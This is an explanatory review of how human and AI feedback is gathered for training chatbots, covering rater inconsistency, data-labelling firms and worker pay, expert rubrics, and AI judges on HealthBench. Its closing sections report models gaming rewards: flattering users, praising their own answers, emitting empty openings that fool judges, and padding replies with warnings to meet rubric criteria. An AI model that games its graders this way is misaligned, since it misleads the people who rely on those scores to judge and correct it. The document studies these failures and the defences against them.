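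Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of the 21 language models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. The researchers did not define a good reply for participants. They told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the scores.

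Participants in the survey mostly agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, scoring them 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their values, and the average score for that was 54. Differences persisted even when people asked almost the same question. In one group of near-identical messages, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

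The choice of participants also changed how the models ranked. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Rankings from random samples of 100 people were also unstable, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues tested who would gain or lose when a small group chose one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 white Americans was at least as good for the US sample as a whole as one chosen by a representative 100, but it was worse for non-white participants. A company that looked only at the average would miss this. When the best single model for the US sample appeared with three others, it was a participant's first choice 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time.

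PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Its slider ratings show how strongly someone likes a reply, which a choice between two replies does not. But people use sliders in different ways, and placing a reply on a scale takes more thought than picking a favourite.

*PluriHarms* (2026) extended this approach to judgments of harm by asking people in the United States how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Predictions tailored to each person were more accurate than those based on the group's consensus, which suggests that people's judgments differed in ways a model could learn. The study did not cover chatbots' replies.

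### When there may be no preference to record

Tailoring a chatbot to someone's preferences assumes that those preferences exist. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine different people's answers. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion but answered anyway.

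Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. They illustrated them with 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart:

| Kind of response | Example, with one person's scores | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Remove or give less weight | 25 |
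| Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about Kanye West: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misunderstands the task or does not read | A reply that repeats the question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen participants | 4 |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, even if it is unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training | 1 |

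They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A company can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two replies, or compare a person's answers to different items about the same value. Failing the repeat test suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. None of the tests can detect when raters consistently interpret a word differently from one another. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while answering different questions.

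The 44 cases do not show how common each kind is in PRISM, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and classified them by judgment. Participants also scored replies alongside other replies, so context could change a score even when the participant had a preference. For example, the same person might give a plain greeting 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a broken one.

The wider estimates of inconsistency are less secure. For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs of ratings (20%), but they had matched the pairs only by the similarity of their prompts. When they required the replies to match too, 65 of the 136 remained, so many of the others may reflect real differences between replies. The equivalent figure for *PluriHarms* was 36% of 673 pairs, but 392 of those pairs compared requests that the researchers expected people to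 rate differently.

The remaining 281 pairs from *PluriHarms* provide better evidence. They come from three sets of requests treated as equivalent, and in 16.7% of them the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One participant gave 100 to a request about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. One version of the reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power, so a participant might reasonably have considered one more harmful.

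### Removing inconsistent people

The most striking result in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is that removing inconsistent participants reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. They measured inconsistency for this analysis without using repeated items. Instead, they grouped the *PluriHarms* requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person

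inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance among randomly chosen ratings by the same person

A ratio well below 1 means that the person gave similar ratings to requests on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treated this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. The half of participants with the lower ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half.

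They then simulated panels of five people, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half of participants reversed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The filter removed half the participants rather than a few unreliable ones. The researchers did not compare it with removing a random half, which would show how many verdicts change simply because the pool is different.

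The measure may also penalise careful judgment. Suppose a theme contains two mild requests and two dangerous ones. Someone who rates them 90, 90, 95 and 95 has little variance within the theme, while someone who rates them 20, 25, 85 and 90 has a lot. If the second person draws the same distinction in every theme, their ratio will be close to 1 and they will appear to have no stable views. Removing such people would leave a stricter panel, which is what the researchers found, but not necessarily a more reliable one.

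The analysis does show that filtering raters by consistency can change the conclusions drawn from a dataset about harm. A company that filters this way is therefore making a decision about values as well as quality. It could not avoid that decision by screening people in advance, because age, politics, education and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering would improve a reward model.

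### What a weak preference is worth

Inconsistent answers can still be informative. If someone chooses reply A over reply B three times out of four, they have a weak preference for A. The Bradley–Terry model can use such data because it predicts only how often a reply will win. Single answers from many people can reveal the same tendency as repeated answers from one person. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences, because a person who weighs different considerations on different days is still weighing real considerations.

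Even non-attitudes may do limited harm if they are random. If 30% of raters have no opinion and click at random, and 75% of the rest prefer A, then A will win 67.5% of the time (0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50%). The reward model will underestimate the strength of the preference but get its direction right. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that removing low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate.

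That argument is weaker when the inconsistency has a pattern. If people without an opinion tend to click the left-hand reply, or judge a request by one alarming word, a model can learn that habit. Shuffling the replies, as Picture This did with its images, corrects for the preference for the left-hand side but not for the reaction to an alarming word. A more elaborate statistical model could estimate the word's effect if the company had collected differently worded versions of the same request.

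Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether inattention explains most of the inconsistency, and respond that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content. Inattention is therefore an incomplete explanation, although people can pay attention to a check and then lose interest in the next item.

Basic testing would be inexpensive. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If a job has 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone clicking at random but not to rank raters precisely. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 80% could easily score between 65% and 95%.

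### Raters who use a chatbot

A consistent answer may also come from a chatbot. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise a text and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model. They based the estimate on workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written summaries. It covers one writing task, in which a chatbot could save workers most of the effort, so the rate may differ among people who compare replies.

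Chatbot use is harder to detect when raters compare replies than when they write text. A pasted summary appears all at once and has a style that can be examined, but a rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better submits only a click. Companies can ask raters not to do this, as Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants not to submit machine-written survey answers, but asking does not identify the raters who do it anyway.

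The checks in the recent incentive papers could even favour raters who rely on a chatbot, because it can produce the signs of attention they measure even when the rater hasn't examined the replies. A chatbot that gives stable answers will help raters match their own earlier choices. It will probably do well on test questions that a reward model selected for having obvious answers. It will also tend to choose the stronger model's replies, so Cai and Li's method would class its user as attentive. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule has the same weakness, because it rewards raters who follow a shared cue, and a chatbot can provide one.

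This matters most when a company is paying to learn what people think. A rater who uses a chatbot to check a reply for arithmetic mistakes may give a better label. But if a rater asks a chatbot which of two replies a grieving person would find more comforting, the company records a machine's prediction as a human preference.

### What outsiders can check

Other researchers can repeat these checks only if a dataset contains the necessary information:

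| Question | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Does a rater give stable answers? | Rater IDs and repeated items |
| Do raters favour one side of the screen? | The position of each reply, preferably in shuffled order |
| Does wording change the answer? | Equivalent items with different wording |
| Do groups of people disagree? | Rater IDs linked to background information |
| Did raters understand the criteria alike? | The full instructions and, ideally, raters' explanations |

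Many public datasets lack some of this information. Kirk and colleagues criticise earlier collections for small or unrepresentative groups of raters, missing IDs and background details, and poor documentation of what raters were told to value. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and *PluriHarms* for their reanalysis because more widely used preference datasets rarely include two judgements of the same item by the same person. If a file lists only a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply, without their positions on the screen, researchers also can't check whether raters tended to choose the one on the left.

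PRISM is unusually open to inspection because its ratings are linked by ID to survey profiles, and some people happened to rate identical replies more than once. Outsiders can test how wording affects the ratings of *PluriHarms* participants, but not whether participants would repeat an answer, because none of them rated the same request twice. DICES, an earlier dataset of safety judgments, has several raters for each conversation and includes their demographic details.

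AI companies have disclosed some of this for their early models. In their 2022 papers, OpenAI and Anthropic described how they recruited raters, what they asked them to do and how often the raters agreed. Anthropic also released many of its comparisons. An agreement rate measures how much raters differed overall. Readers would need the individual records to find out whether a few people caused most of the disagreement, or whether raters would have given the same answers a week later.

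Publishing those records puts the raters' privacy at risk. PRISM's conversations cover subjects such as religion, abortion and family relationships, and its profiles include age, ethnicity and country. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms, looked for identifying details and prohibited users of the data from trying to identify participants, but they acknowledge that some risk remains.

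## Data companies, expert raters and written rubrics, 2016–2026

AI developers usually buy most of their labels from data companies, which find the workers, give them tasks and check their answers. These companies therefore hold many of the records that an outsider would need to check preference data. Their workers once mostly labelled items or compared replies, but many now write lists of criteria for an AI model to apply.

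### From open markets to managed workforces

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale AI in San Francisco in 2016. Its early customers included developers of self-driving cars, who needed people to outline vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Scale recruited many of them through Remotasks, a platform it ran under a separate name in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Remotasks trained its workers and had reviewers check their submissions, so it managed them more closely than Mechanical Turk did. Tan and Cabato of the Washington Post interviewed 36 Remotasks workers in the Philippines in 2023, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. Scale replied that delays were "exceedingly rare".

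OpenAI used another intermediary, Sama, to build a filter for toxic text. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that about three dozen Sama employees in Kenya had read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI's contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said that the price also covered its infrastructure, salaries and benefits, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said it had asked for 70. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

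Training chatbots soon required labellers with other skills. Edwin Chen founded Surge AI in 2020 to sell more carefully written and judged text, and its workers use a platform called DataAnnotation. According to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies through interviews conducted by an AI. So many AI developers asked Mercor for professionals who could produce training data that it changed its business. Companies in the trade now advertise for lawyers, chefs, police sergeants and experts in the humour of North American teenagers.

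In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to lead Meta's AI work. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had intended to spend about $200 million with the company that year but now planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. Meta's rivals had good reason to worry, because instructions to raters can reveal a model's weaknesses and what its developer hopes to improve. Scale said that its business remained strong and that it would protect customers' data, but in July it dismissed about 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors.

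### What workers can see and whom they can ask

On Mechanical Turk, workers saw the requester's name and could read other workers' reviews before accepting a task. Mercor's workers know the customer only as "the client" and the project only by a code name. If they find out who the customer is, their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues.

The AI developer decides what data it wants, and the data company turns that into instructions for workers, who may see only their own step. Dzieza interviewed a former tutor who slowed recordings to a tenth of their normal speed and marked when each speaker started and stopped. He guessed that he was helping a chatbot hold more natural conversations, but nobody had told him. Knowing what a label is for could help workers with borderline items, such as deciding whether "huh" counts as an interruption.

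Stiennon and colleagues answered their raters' questions in a chat room and themselves trained models on the raters' judgments. A Mercor worker's questions go to a manager at the data company, who may not know what the developer wants either. One worker described being sent a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment".

The data company also decides who keeps working. The developer can refuse a batch or switch to another company, but the data company's managers, reviewers and software evaluate individual workers. A rejection on Mechanical Turk at least concerned a particular task, whereas Surge's workers often learn that they have lost their jobs when they log in and find no tasks. One man who was training voice models to respond with suitable feeling found that the support button had stopped working too, and he never learned whether the problem was the quality of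 his work, his hours or something else.

Secrecy also weakens workers' bargaining position. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that workers cannot demand what they are worth if they cannot prove what they have done.

### Revenue, pay and numbers of workers

Most of these companies are private, but in July 2026 The Information, citing a financial document, reported that Mercor had taken in $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of AI models. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and Mercor expected that rate to reach $2.8 billion by December. It paid contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million over the six months.

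In November, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation in October 2025. Surge's valuation had reached $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

Counts of workers are harder to interpret. Foody wrote that Mercor's network had more than five million experts, but in March the company had told Dzieza that around 30,000 people worked on its platform each week. The larger number presumably includes many people who have signed up and are waiting for work. In late 2025, Bloomberg's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reported that Mercor paid professionals over $1.5 million a day. Divided among 30,000 people, that is about $350 a week each. The two figures are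 months apart, so the average is rough, but it suggests that many of those working in a given week worked part time or for modest pay.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes advertised rates of $150 an hour or more in a trade that is precarious even for elite workers. The best recent survey of ordinary data workers in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA (a branch of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15.

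| Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text for Sama in Kenya, 2021–2022 | $1.32–$2 after tax | Time |
| Data work in the United States, 2025 | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Tagging Instagram videos through Mercor, late 2025 | $21, then $16 | Dzieza |
| Contract roles advertised by Mercor, late 2025 | $20–$185 | Bloomberg |
| Start-up chief executives and investors at Surge, late 2025 | up to $1,000 | Bloomberg |

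The Reuters Institute interviewed four freelance journalists for *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Two, who worked for Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, earned more from AI training than from journalism. The other two, who worked for an outsourcing company and a German start-up, usually earned less.

### Time limits, monitoring and sudden closures

Hourly rates don't account for unpaid time. In the AWU-CWA survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay while no tasks were available. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. With eight more hours of unpaid waiting, that worker would earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

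In the same survey, more than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers lack control. Its publishers campaign on labour issues, and the 160 respondents cannot represent the whole trade, so the percentages are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

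Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers at several companies. Nearly everyone he asked about Mercor said demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. People across the industry described a cycle that would explain this. A developer buys a batch of data, tries it on a model and asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task take longer, but the data company has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or tells people to work faster. Projects pause while the developer tests each batch, and they end when it has enough data or changes supplier.

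Projects can end abruptly. One of Mercor's projects for Meta employed about 5,000 people to tag videos at $21 an hour. Forbes reported that workers had expected it to last until December 2025. Mercor closed it in early November and invited them to a new project with nearly identical tasks but no team leads to answer questions. The new project paid $16 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Mercor told Forbes that the workers' claims were "inaccurate". It told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes a project that was meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months but provided ten hours a week for two weeks, then ended one morning without notice.

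Mercor also tracks working time with a program called Insightful, which records what people do on their computers and can lead to deductions for time it classes as unproductive. Data companies say they need such software to count hours and catch people who use AI. But workers can turn it off, and a television producer named Chris, afraid of losing his place for being slow, did so and worked unpaid while he read instructions and whenever he ran over the target time. His timesheets would have made the target look realistic. If others did the same, managers relying on the records could have cut the target further.

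At least one tight deadline affected the data. A retail expert had to write requests that a chatbot could not answer, and Mercor cut her target time per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, the time-tracking software, and asked two chatbots how to word a request that they could not answer.

It is less clear how often this happens or how much it lowers label quality. Neither the survey nor Dzieza's interviews compared labels produced under generous and tight limits. A data company could measure the effect on quality by assigning limits at random and having experts grade the labels without knowing which limit applied.

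The earlier experiments on pay give some reason to expect harm to data quality. Ho and colleagues argued that workers on Mechanical Turk take care because they believe it improves their chance of being paid. Workers who think accounts close at random have no such reason, and those who see slower colleagues disappear have a reason to hurry. But well-paid professionals who want to stay on a project may work very carefully. Three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in the six months before March 2026 concerned employment status rather than data quality, alleging that the company controls its contractors so closely that they are really employees.

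### Why experts write rubrics

By 2025, according to Dzieza, developers worried that training on preferences between pairs of replies produced chatbots that sounded clever but remained unreliable. Chatbots had improved faster at programming because software could check whether code ran and gave the right output. Financial analysis and advertising copy had no such test, so developers paid professionals to write rubrics for judging them.

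The result is a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with points, against which an output is graded. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to the landlord about a broken boiler, and an expert writes these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date the boiler failed | 5 | Met | Met |
| Asks for a repair by a specific date | 4 | Not met | Met |
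| Stays polite | 3 | Met | Met |
| Cites a law that does not exist | −6 | Not met | Met |

An AI judge decides whether each reply meets each criterion. The score is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Reply A gets 8 of 12 points, or 67%. Reply B meets every positive criterion but loses six points for the false citation, so it gets 50%. If the judge doesn't notice that the citation is false, B scores 100% and ranks above A.

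The expert writes the rubric only once. If it costs $300 and the judge applies it to 10,000 replies during training, that comes to three cents a reply, plus the cost of running the judge. In reinforcement learning, the rubric score can replace the reward model's score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested this at Scale AI and found that it worked better than having a judge give each reply a single overall mark.

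A reward model is trained to infer what raters prefer from their choices, and it may learn to favor longer answers. Anyone can read a rubric and see what earns points. But merits and faults that the rubric's writer did not think to include do not affect the score.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) offers some evidence that written criteria also help AI judges. An AI judge's scores for medical replies had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores when it used a rubric and 0.26 when it did not. The reported significance levels imply that the comparison covered only about 50 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

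### HealthBench and its judge

The best-documented set of rubrics is HealthBench, a test of medical advice that Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, nearly ten per conversation. A criterion might add points for telling someone to seek emergency care, or subtract them for recommending a dangerous dose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model was used to grade responses against these criteria.

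To test the judge, OpenAI asked physicians to grade some of the same replies on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the results in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Most cases were graded by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

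Pairs of physicians agreed on 78% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases. The resulting kappa is roughly 0.38.

OpenAI used another measure, macro F1, which allows for the imbalance. It averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that the judge finds. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, and OpenAI concluded that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75% across parts of the data.

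Later tests do not all show this parity. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, AI judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 on a set of English cases where the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The two physicians who graded each Japanese case agreed on 75.6% of criteria, but their overall scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks.

An AI judge cannot simply replace physicians, even if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. Averaging many physicians' verdicts should therefore partly cancel out their mistakes, while a single AI judge has the same tendencies on every reply it grades.

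*MeditronFO* (2026) shows how much those habits can affect scores. Its researchers graded an OpenAI model with Google's Gemma-4-31B and compared the scores with OpenAI's own, which came from GPT-4.1. Gemma's scores were 6.9 percentage points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on a harder subset, but 6.4 points lower on the physicians' shared criteria. On that shared set, Gemma matched physicians' verdicts with a macro F1 of 0.698, slightly better than the 0.672 for physicians matched against one another. Two judges can therefore seem equally reliable and still score the same model quite differently. No single correction would remove the difference, because it changed direction between the subsets. The researchers decided to compare only models graded by the same judge.

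Better questions could reduce some of the physicians' disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But this effect accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians on a Chinese benchmark, found that difficult cases often involved plausible replies that left something important implicit, such as when a patient should go to hospital. One doctor may accept an implied warning that another would want spelled out, and a rubric can settle this in advance only if its writer anticipates the disagreement.

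### From written principles to AI feedback

A rubric lets an AI model apply an expert's criteria to a particular request. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in 2022, had already used a short list of written principles for many requests at once. Its training had two stages:

1. A model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer in the light of a principle chosen at random and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers.
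2. The new model wrote two replies to each request. A second model read one of the principles and estimated the probability that each reply fitted it better. Those probabilities became labels for a reward model, which Anthropic used in reinforcement learning.

People still compared replies for helpfulness, and the reward model learned from both sets of comparisons. People also still made judgments about harm, but they did so by choosing and wording 16 principles. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities became too extreme, so Anthropic's researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

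Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google then compared human and AI feedback in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained one summarising model on comparisons made by people and another on comparisons made by AI. People preferred the two models' summaries equally often. Human and AI judgments are still not interchangeable, because the AI judge had learned from a great deal of human writing, and summaries are easier to judge than legal or medical advice.

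Developers now use AI feedback in much of their training. For *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI gave a judge model the company's written safety rules and used the model's grades as a reward. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a much longer constitution and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies.

People still decide what a good reply should contain and how many points each quality deserves. They write the requests, check each other's rubrics and compare the judge's verdicts with their own. In Dzieza's account, some workers also write a model answer to a request or explain every step they took to reach it. Others spend days inventing a company's emails, slides and forecasts so another team can test how an AI agent works with these documents.

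Some of this work disappears as models improve, because developers often want rubrics only for requests that their model cannot yet handle. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had been submitting three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he asked about, and he was lucky to complete one. The project soon ended. Selecting requests this way directs experts' time to a model's weaknesses, but their rubrics do not reflect what users ordinarily ask.

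### Gaming a rubric

A model trained on rubric scores can learn to score well with the judge without improving in the way the expert intended. *Constitutional AI* reported an early example, in which models trained for too long began adding the same comforting phrases to most of their replies to harmful requests because the reward model scored those phrases highly.

In 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* that their model, trained with rubrics, had started to open replies by praising the user and to praise its own answers. Such remarks can persuade a judge that a reply meets a criterion when it does not. The team collected examples and wrote another rubric to penalise them. The 2025 report on *Kimi K2*, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, lists rules against the same two habits. It also warns that the company's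 rubrics may favour confident answers to questions that call for doubt, a bias that Hosking and colleagues had found in human raters.

AI judges can also approve answers that have no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked judges to compare answers with a known correct one. A reply containing only a colon or a phrase like "Thought process:" often passed. The researchers discovered the problem when a model in training collapsed into writing only such openings. A human rater would not approve an empty answer, so the checks that companies developed for careless raters would not have prepared anyone for this failure.

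A model can also exploit a rubric without deceiving the judge. Most positive criteria reward a reply for including something, so a medical reply that lists every possible warning will meet the criteria about chest pain and dehydration, even if a worried parent cannot find the advice that matters. A penalty for irrelevant warnings would help, but the rubric's writer has to think of it and the judge has to apply it consistently. Grading the finished model with a different judge may expose tricks that work only on the one used in training.

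*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search the medical literature, combines several of these defences. Its rubrics include penalties, and it compares its AI judges' scores. Ordinary software checks each citation against a log of what the agent looked up, so an agent cannot earn credit by inventing a plausible reference. The researchers have set aside 52 answers for physicians to grade on the same criteria without seeing the AI judges' scores, and they fixed the sample and analysis before any grading began.
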